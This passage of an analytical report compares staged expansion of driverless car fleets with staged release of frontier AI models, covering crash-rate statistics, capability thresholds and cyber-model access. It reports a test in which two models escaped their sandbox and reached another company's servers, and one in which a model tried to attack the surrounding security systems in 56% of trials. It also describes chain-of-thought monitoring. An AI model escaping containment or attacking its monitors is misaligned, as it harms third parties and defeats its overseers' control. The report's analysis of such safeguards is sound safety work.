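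Outsiders thus knew the order of the stages and the kind of safety work Google considered necessary, but not how strong each safeguard had to be. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on the day access widened, so no one outside Google could examine it beforehand.

Google repeated the pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave Carbon to some of its cyber defenders while it continued testing safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). On 10 November it extended access to Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

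GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon each had a wider release 13 days after the announcement of limited access. A fixed testing period would produce this pattern, whereas a demanding milestone would probably take some models longer to meet than others. Three releases by two companies are too few to establish which approach the companies used, and two weeks may be enough time for the planned tests. If the companies had published a pass mark, readers could tell whether access widened because of the test results or because a set period had ended.

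### The argument over limited access

The main argument for limited access is that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities. Flynn (2026), a Google vice president, calls this an "adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, which introduces the Fairwind Program. Google now gives its strongest cyber models to selected defenders through this program. It started with more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the makers of widely used software. Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects many people who never get access to the model.

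One objection is that the chosen organisations gain an advantage over everyone else. A bank with early access can secure its systems sooner than a smaller competitor, and the developer may favour its own customers. Organisations apply to Fairwind through a Google Cloud account team, so the programme may also bring business to Google.

Contracts can reduce this advantage. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants, a ban on sharing or reselling access, and a rule that only internal security teams may use the model. Partners must also track what their employees do with it. These terms make it harder to use the model for ordinary commercial gain, but they don't help organisations that Google turns down. Published admission criteria and a right of appeal would help those organisations.

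Limited access also means fewer outside testers. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) that nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways". Unusual failures are more likely to appear with more users. However, if the failure is a jailbreak that produces a working cyberattack, the public is harmed in discovering it. Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards on a weaker model was a sensible compromise, because many people could attack the safeguards while a successful attack would do less harm.

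The kind of early testers matters as well as the number. Defenders who use Argon without cyber guardrails can reveal how capable it is, but they cannot test the guardrails that the public release depends on. Google also had business testers such as Deloitte and LexisNexis, but ordinary business use does not involve trying to break the guardrails. A limited stage should include people assigned to attack the version the public will receive.

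The most serious objection is that restrictions leave out defenders who need help. OpenAI complained that the government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said the process should not become the long-term default. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports a similar admission that OpenAI's own limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Defenders outside Google's early testing programme could not use Argon, which Google says its testers used to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed sensitive personal information and that other advanced models had missed.

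Supporters of limits accept this drawback. Willison, who was not among Anthropic's trusted partners, considered the security risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Defenders outside Fairwind can still use Google's code-repair tool with its publicly available models.

Which side is right depends largely on how soon attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in an April 2026 cybersecurity plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated. If a rival is about to publish comparable weights, a restricted release delays defenders and barely hinders attackers. But if the developer is several months ahead, a restricted release could give defenders a very valuable head start.

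The window also has to be long enough for defenders to repair vulnerabilities. Flynn writes that doing this by hand takes weeks, in which case 13 days would be too short, although Google claims that its tools cut the work to minutes. After the wider release, vetted defenders keep the version without guardrails while the public gets the guarded one, so the defenders retain an advantage for as long as the guardrails work.

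On balance, applying different safeguards to different users seems better than withholding the whole model from the public, provided the safeguards have withstood serious attempts to break them. Most people lose little under this approach, and the developer can focus its vetting on the few who need the dangerous functions.

### Internal deployment as a stage of its own

All these arguments about access leave out the danger a model can pose before outsiders get it. METR warned in 2025 that a capable model could cause harm inside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed such a case. While it was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, they escaped from their sandbox and gained access to servers belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

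OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. It concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had the protection it needed but did not use it in its own evaluation. A milestone for public release would not have helped, because the breach happened before any release.

The case for treating internal use as a stage rests on OpenAI's current distinction between two kinds of cyber risk. The first is misuse by malicious users, which a company greatly reduces by keeping the model in-house. The second is unauthorised action by the model itself, which requires only computing power, tools and a network connection. Internal agents may have more of all three than customers do.

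OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. This amounts to a staged internal release, with small runs before large ones. But OpenAI's account of 1 September described the requirements only in general terms, so outsiders could not tell how demanding they were.

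One of OpenAI's tests could supply a more precise milestone. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Before connecting a new model to the internet, a developer could require that it make no such attempts over a stated number of trials. A failure would give the developer a clear reason to stop, though a pass would not prove that the model is safe, since real work offers temptations that the test's designers did not think of.

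A developer must run a model to learn how dangerous it is, so a rule that applies only after a model is rated Critical comes too late for the tests that establish the rating. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with Astra by tightening its controls in August, when it merely could not rule out the Critical level. The safer default is to treat every new frontier model as potentially Critical until the tests are complete.

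A developer can then widen internal deployment in steps, much as a driverless fleet expands. The model might first run on isolated machines for a few evaluators, with monitoring that can stop it. More staff could use it next, and later it could work for longer without supervision or use the company's own code and networks. This would delay some research, including safety research, but it would also limit what the model could access while its developer is still learning what it can do.

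## Choosing vehicle milestones and the miles needed to test them

In California, a driverless fleet's permit to move to its next stage depends mainly on miles driven and a description of a safety case. SFCTA's proposal for San Francisco would add maximum rates for crashes, injuries, deaths, blocked emergency crews and long stops. A company can test itself against some of these limits within months, but testing others, especially the limit on deaths, takes more driving than an early stage provides.

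### What each candidate measures

The last column of this table describes what a company could do, not what any company has done.

| Candidate | What it measures | How the figure could improve without safer driving |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Experience on the road | The company repeats easy routes |
| Disengagements | How often the system fails or the safety driver takes over | Safety drivers wait longer before taking over |
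| Crashes | Collisions per mile | The company picks quiet streets or leaves out minor contacts |
| Injuries | Harm to people per mile | More of the cars travel empty |
| Deaths | The worst outcome | The company applies before it has driven far enough to expect one |
| Blocked emergency vehicles | Incidents that crews report | Crews stop filing reports |
| Unplanned stops | How often a car stands in a traffic lane beyond a set time | Remote staff move the car just before the limit |
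| Completed safety case | Whether the argument and evidence are ready | The company makes narrow claims that are easy to support |

Disengagements are easy to count but make a poor milestone. A safety driver adds to the total by taking over early out of caution, but not by waiting and getting lucky. A company that needs a lower rate could tell its drivers to wait, which would make testing more dangerous. The total also gives a needless takeover the same weight as a narrowly avoided crash.

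Disengagements stop being a useful measure once the safety driver leaves, so SFCTA applies its limit of 500,000 per 100 million miles, or one every 200 miles, only to companies entering the driverless pilot. SFCTA's fictional company, Omicron, had one every 1,742 miles and passed easily. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the operating data that the maker of a Level 4 car submits for a deployment permit covers miles, collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, but not disengagements. A company's engineers can still use each disengagement to identify a situation that the software may handle badly.

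A safety case can deal with dangers too rare to show up in test mileage, such as a sensor failing on a railway crossing. California requires the description to cover five areas:

- functional safety, meaning what happens when a component fails
- safety of the intended function, meaning what happens when every component works but the design is inadequate
- safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
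- operational safety

A company that wants to enlarge its operating domain may support the updated safety case with simulations as well as road tests. But completing the safety case proves little unless a competent reviewer finds the argument sound. The same is true of a completeness score, such as the one the truck developer Aurora has used.

### Limits on stops and blocked crews

SFCTA keeps its limits for property-damage crashes (132 per 100 million miles), injuries (75) and deaths (1.33) the same at every stage, because it considers worse-than-human driving unacceptable at any stage. It tightens the other limits as the fleet grows. This table gives the most events per 100 million miles that a company may have when it enters each stage.

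| Measure | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum miles so far | 2 million supervised | 1 million driverless | 2 million driverless | 5 million driverless |
| Blocked emergency crews | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Cars that a person or tow truck had to retrieve | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

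A company can measure these events early if they happen anywhere near as often as the limits allow. A fleet exactly at the limit for the first commercial stage would block emergency crews about 30 times in its first million driverless miles. A fleet that blocked them twice as often would have almost no chance of passing.

However, limits per mile allow more incidents in total as the fleet grows. A company driving 4 million miles a month, about what Omicron reaches by the end of the simulation, could block emergency crews eight times a month and stay within the strictest limit. A regulator should therefore also track the monthly count.

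A two-minute limit on stops can also give a company a reason to move a car that should stay where it is, such as one that may have a person under it. Regulators should therefore exclude stops that follow a collision from the limit, or review them separately.

### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose a fleet crashes at a rate of *r* per mile and drives *m* miles. If crashes are independent and the rate is constant, the expected number of crashes is *rm*, and the chance of having none is exp(−*rm*). A fleet that averages one crash per million miles therefore has a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without a crash.

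The same formula gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a limit. For 95% confidence, a fleet exactly at the limit must have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Setting exp(−*rm*) to 0.05 makes *rm* about 3, so at SFCTA's limit of 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 225 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether test driving could demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's reliability. Their best-known answer is that it would take 275 million miles without a death. They used essentially the same formula with the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, while SFCTA labels its 1.33 as a figure for 2022. A lower death rate among human drivers means a driverless fleet must drive further to show that it is no worse.

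A test that allows no deaths also fails many fleets that are safer than the limit requires. Over 225 million miles, a fleet whose true death rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and a fleet at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. Allowing one death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 357 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to meet two harder goals, measuring its rate to within 20% and showing that it is 20% better than people. A fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of showing it if it drives the distance in the last row.

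| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

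Measuring the rate of any type of event to within 20% takes about 96 events. Deaths are rare, so measuring their rate takes a very large number of miles. A safer fleet has fewer events per mile, so measuring its safety takes more miles.

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The largest fleet is now much bigger. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had more than 220 million miles of data through March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, it could drive another 225 million in just over a year.

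The death rate is still not a workable milestone for an early stage, because a company needs thousands of cars on public roads to collect the evidence that quickly. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software and adding new places. Miles driven with an old version in Phoenix are weaker evidence about a new version in San Francisco. Crashes are not always independent either, because one faulty update can affect every car at once.

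### What the mileage rules can detect

At SFCTA's rate for human drivers of 132 property-damage crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would average 0.066 crashes over California's 50,000-mile minimum. It would have no crashes 94% of the time, and a fleet with ten times that crash rate would have none 52% of the time. Even over the 500,000 miles that California requires of heavy trucks in each testing phase, a fleet at the human rate would average only 0.66 crashes.

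The California minimum is more useful for gathering other evidence. In 50,000 miles a car may brake hard many times and get stuck repeatedly, and the DMV can ask for more information about these events. But the application rules set no maximum rate for any of them, so an applicant does not know in advance how many the DMV will accept.

SFCTA's longer distances work better. The next table shows how often a fleet would be within the limit of 132 when it reaches each minimum distance.

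| Driverless miles | Crashes allowed | Half the human rate | Human rate | Twice the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 86% | 62% | 26% |
| 2 million | 2 | 85% | 51% | 10% |
| 5 million | 6 | 95% | 51% | 2% |

At one million miles, the test wrongly stops 38% of fleets that are as safe as human drivers and wrongly passes 26% of fleets that crash twice as often. At five million miles, it stops nearly all fleets with twice the human crash rate, but by then the company has passed through two stages of commercial service.

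A fleet twice as bad has more than a 26% chance of leaving the pilot, because a company that misses the limit can keep driving and pass later if its rate falls. Each new check gives it another chance to pass by luck. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the check dates in advance and requiring a stricter limit for repeat attempts.

Showing that a fleet drives better than humans takes a longer test. If a regulator allowed at most 12 property-damage crashes in 14.7 million miles, a fleet that crashed at the human rate would pass only 5% of the time, while one that crashed half as often would pass about 82% of the time. A large operator could drive that far before its last expansion, but a new company could not complete the test before expanding for the first time.

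### What Omicron's record shows

Omicron went onto provisional status after one crash in its first 308,638 driverless miles, a rate of 324 per 100 million miles. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 8 to about 1,800. A third of fleets exactly as safe as human drivers would have had at least one crash over that distance.

SFCTA describes the 324 as an injury rate, but its table lists one property-damage crash and no injuries. The distinction matters because the limit is 75 for injuries and 132 for property-damage crashes. Omicron's rate was 77 when it left the pilot, which met the limit for property-damage crashes but would have exceeded the limit for injuries.

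While on provisional status, Omicron had to report a lower rate every quarter until the rate fell below 132, which happened in May 2024. Any company with one crash on its record can meet that condition by driving more miles without another crash, even if it has fixed nothing. The rule would be stronger if the company also had to explain the crash and show what it had changed.

More driving narrowed the uncertainty slowly. When Omicron reached the last stage in April 2027, it had driven 19.5 million driverless miles and had 18 property-damage crashes, a rate of 92 per 100 million miles. The 95% interval ran from 55 to 146, so even this many miles were not quite enough to prove that Omicron's crash rate was lower than the human rate.

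Long stops gave a much clearer result because Omicron had 2,396 stops of more than two minutes over the same distance, enough to measure the rate to within about 4%. These stops also delayed the company the longest. Its rate had to fall from about 15,500 per 100 million miles to below 12,500, and SFCTA notes that Omicron could have advanced 18 months earlier, in October 2025, if it had solved the problem sooner. A target based on a frequent event can thus reflect a company's engineering work, whereas its crash rate may change mostly by chance.

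### Waymo's crash record

The best independent evidence on a real driverless fleet comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study is a preprint that has been submitted to a journal.

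The main difficulty was that driverless-vehicle companies have had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers often do not report even real crashes. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted "maybe" as yes, which worked against Waymo. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, from all companies, met this standard.

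Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. The researchers left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

| Crash involvements per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
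|---|---|---|---|
| All severities | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The first two results are strong. Even at the upper end of its interval, Waymo's overall crash rate was 60% below the human rate. The cyclist result is based on three crashes, so it could mean that Waymo was much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

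The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but the human rate for the same areas implies only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on just 25 Waymo crashes, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 4% to 58%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the smaller reduction there might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

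Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance and adds Atlanta. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Based on a count of three, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

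Waymo benefits if these numbers look good, but it takes its crash counts from reports required by federal law and publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, although its own researchers wrote them. The IIHS study supports the main finding with a different method, so it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers did on similar streets.

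That conclusion is limited to Waymo, the only company that published the mileage Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate a crash rate. They therefore could not calculate one for Cruise, which had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in their sample.

### How the choice of comparison changes the result

If a milestone's terms are vague, the same fleet can pass or fail depending on how they are read. SFCTA counts a physical impact that causes any property damage as a crash. In the IIHS sample, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes of all kinds, or about 745 per 100 million miles. Removing those with injuries would still leave a rate several times SFCTA's limit of 132. But only 43 crashes were serious enough to report to the police and involved no known injury, a rate of 86 per 100 million miles, which is within the limit.

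Comparisons with human drivers can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, national statistics record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's rate usually counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it is more fairly compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Waymo puts the 2022 US figures at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

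SFCTA's limit of 132 appears to count crashes. If so, it is about 1.8 times too strict for a single fleet, and the equivalent limit would be roughly 235. SFCTA calls its figures placeholders and says that a real scheme would need local rates and better data on human crashes, so it could correct both problems before anyone applied the limits.

The choice of local rate has an even larger effect. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo uses the places where it operates, gives more weight to the districts where it drives most, and raises the human rate to account for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is 76% lower than the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study and 90% lower in Waymo's,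 though the two studies also cover different years and define Waymo's injury crashes differently.

Both benchmarks are defensible, and Waymo passes either way. A less capable fleet might pass one and fail the other, so a regulator should choose the benchmark before it sees the results.

It must also decide which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The average crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". SFCTA suggests considering the rate for alert, attentive drivers instead. Waymo says it uses such a driver as a standard in its collision avoidance tests, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and attentive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. For now, the local average is the more practical milestone, though the attentive driver is a better standard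 for simulated tests.

### What crash rates leave out

Injury rates depend partly on how many people were in the car. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of 64 crashes had no one inside, so fewer people were exposed to harm. Teoh and colleagues accept that this may benefit the public, but note that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add to total traffic. A company could improve its injury rate by driving more empty miles, which is a good reason to report occupied and empty miles separately.

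Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because such crashes are left out of police data on human drivers. If a driverless car stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide with each other, the comparison doesn't include the crash. It also doesn't include blocked ambulances or stalled traffic, so SFCTA's separate limits on these events are useful even for a fleet with an excellent crash record.

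The record also covers only certain conditions. Waymo compares its cars with people on surface streets in cities with little or no snowfall, and Quartz reports that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped. This gives little evidence of how safe the cars would be on freeways or icy roads. A company that wants to add either should have to meet a new milestone for it, starting with a small fleet.

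In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, 2026). The institute also wants better federal data, and Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its miles by month and place, and whether a person was supervising the car. Without those figures, a regulator can count a company's crashes but cannot tell whether the company has met a milestone based on crashes per mile.

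## Choosing AI capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A driverless car company must reach a milestone before it expands, while an AI developer must add protections once its model reaches a capability threshold. Too little testing therefore has opposite effects in the two fields. A car company that hasn't driven its 50,000 miles cannot expand, but an AI developer that tests too little finds no dangerous abilities, so its model looks safe to release. The developer also benefits from low scores, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. A threshold policy has to specify how thoroughly the developer must test for dangerous abilities, as well as what it must do if it finds any.

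### From a harm to a stopping rule

A threshold policy works in five steps. The rules on biological weapons that OpenAI published in April 2025 show all of them:

1. Name a harm. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. Define the ability that would enable it. At the High level, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
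3. Choose tests that give early warning. OpenAI thinks that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so it tests how well a model can troubleshoot experiments.
4. Tie safeguards to the level. A High model needs protection against misuse before release, and security controls while OpenAI is developing it.
5. State when to stop. At the Critical level, a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

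A developer's measurements depend on which harms it chooses to track. OpenAI tracks only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion because it did not meet these criteria, while Google DeepMind's policy still covers harmful manipulation, according to METR.

The definition of the ability also needs a baseline, since "help" means help compared with something. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and keeping that baseline fixed means that small gains from successive models add up. If the baseline were today's tools, each new model might add only a little to the last one, and none would cross the threshold even though the total danger kept growing.

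The connection between the second and third steps is usually the weakest. Nobody can ethically ask a novice to build a weapon, so developers use a safer task and argue that success at it would carry over to building a weapon.

### How four developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases thresholds from four developers. Google DeepMind's level and Anthropic's two weapons levels come from METR's December 2025 comparison. The Anthropic levels are from version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*; version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July. The Meta rows come from version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The last two columns are an assessment of each threshold's wording and do not come from the developers.

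| Threshold | What the model can do | What tests can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Whether it completes an operation unaided | What "reasonably hardened" means, and whether the bottleneck has gone |
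| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems it breaks into, and with how much help | How many is "many", and which systems count |
| Anthropic, lower weapons level | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | How novices do at related tasks with and without the model | What "significantly" means, and how closely the tasks resemble weapons work |
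| Anthropic, upper weapons level | Substantially improve what a moderately resourced state programme with experts can develop | How experts do at design tasks with and without the model | What the programme could have done anyway |
| Anthropic, AI research | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | Trends in models' test scores | Which trend to use, and how much of the change AI caused |
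| Google DeepMind, weapons level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Performance in reference scenarios | How likely an attack is, with and without the model |
| Meta, High | Contribute substantially to a scenario that could lead to a catastrophic outcome | Performance on simulated parts of the scenario | What "substantially" means |
| Meta, a cyber scenario | Find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take an expert team a month or more, at far less cost or time | How long experts take on comparable flaws | How much less is enough |

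Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines them as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Meta instead starts from an outcome, such as a mass-casualty attack, and works back through scenarios to the abilities involved. It does this because it expects the outcomes it wants to prevent to change less than its models' abilities. That is sensible, but Meta still has to test abilities and judge whether a particular ability makes the outcome more likely.

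Meta says that it assigns risk levels before applying safeguards, but one way a model can reach the Critical level depends on whether safeguards could reduce the risk in the planned deployment. A confident team could therefore keep a model at High by assuming that its safeguards will work.

A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in version 3.1 because readers could take it to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity may not double the rate of improvement, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing time.

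OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a more exact number. A model reaches the level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A developer can confirm this only after months of very fast progress, so it is a poor warning, and OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator. OpenAI pairs it with an earlier but vaguer sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

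The boundary between two levels can also be unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including models that can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The Critical definition also concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems. It differs mainly in the number of systems, the range of flaws and the absence of human help, and OpenAI has not put figures on the first two.

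### How test scores become a level

For many of its tests, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a given capability level. Crossing the threshold does not settle whether it has. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores along with other evidence and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI says the determination reflects "holistic judgment".

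OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four biological tests in which Astra refused many of the questions. OpenAI reports both the unadjusted score and a second score that counts each refusal as correct, because a user who got around the refusal might have received a correct answer.

| Test for the High level | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score as marked | Score with refusals counted as correct |
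|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for the hands-on test is the score earned by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The thresholds for the other three tests are estimates of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. These are useful reference points, but an expert's score on written questions doesn't measure how much a novice could do in a laboratory.

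Astra crossed two of the four thresholds on its original scores and three after the adjustment. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High, but noted that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. No published rule sets how many tests a model must pass to count as High.

The thresholds for the Critical biological level are even less firm. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and set provisional pass marks after discussing them internally and consulting outside experts. It surveyed 14 experts for the three new tests and wrote that setting each of these thresholds was "difficult". Astra crossed none of the four. On the test of predicting how changes to a well-studied human protein affect the protein's function, it scored 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60, which is less exact than its two decimal places suggest because it rests on expert opinion.

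### What a few runs can show

Tests of long cyberattacks are expensive, so evaluators may run each one only a few times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, saw a model complete a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. The observed success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so a second model that succeeded six times in ten might be no better.

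The interval hardly matters when the threshold is whether a model can complete the attack at all, because one valid success shows that it can. A record with no successes is much harder to interpret, as is a fleet's record of driving without a death. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

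| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

It takes 59 runs without a success to bring the upper bound on the model's success rate below 5%. Even 5% may be too high, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If attempts are easy to repeat and failures do not alert the target, the developer should limit the chance of success across all the attempts an attacker could make.

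Even fifty-nine failures against one simulated network provide little evidence about a different network with a weaker password policy. To support a claim about networks in general, a developer needs to test many different ones, and the sample size is then the number of networks rather than the number of attempts.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's test of whether a model can find real bugs in its research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41 tasks, and OpenAI placed it below the indicative threshold for High self-improvement. If those tasks are a fair sample of such bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 89%. A developer should treat the result as a close call if the pass mark falls anywhere in that range.

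### How OpenAI designated Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI reached the preliminary finding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also immediately restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation.

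OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. The monitoring system examines a model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. Under those targets, a serious breach could continue for up to an hour, which is a long time in an automated attack. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

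On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and it published the system card two days later. The main evidence was as follows.

| Evidence | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | Full score of 100% | Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training |
| An internal version with 20 recent V8 flaws | Much higher success than GPT-5.6 Sol, plus two previously unknown flaws | Covers one piece of software |
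| A widely used browser | Working attack in 29 hours, then on the official release after 12 more | The first target lacked some production protections |
| A hardened operating system | Full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours | The attacker must already have an account on the machine |
| 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory | 86 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |

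The browser and operating-system tests are the most convincing because they come closest to OpenAI's definition. Astra received a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and could use up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. The length of the browser test also mattered, because a tester who stopped it after a day would have recorded a failure.

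It is less certain whether these results meet the definition word for word. The first Critical condition requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described two such systems from its own tests. Irregular also reported previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Those failures are weak evidence of a limit on Astra's abilities, because a model able to solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

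A strict reader could have kept Astra at High. But OpenAI's decision not to was reasonable, because a threshold meant as a warning should apply before a model has broken into every kind of critical system. A clearer rule would list the targets in advance. For example, a model might count as Critical if it breaks into two of five named types of current, fully protected software within 72 hours and without human hints. These numbers are only illustrative, but outsiders could check a model's results against a rule this specific.

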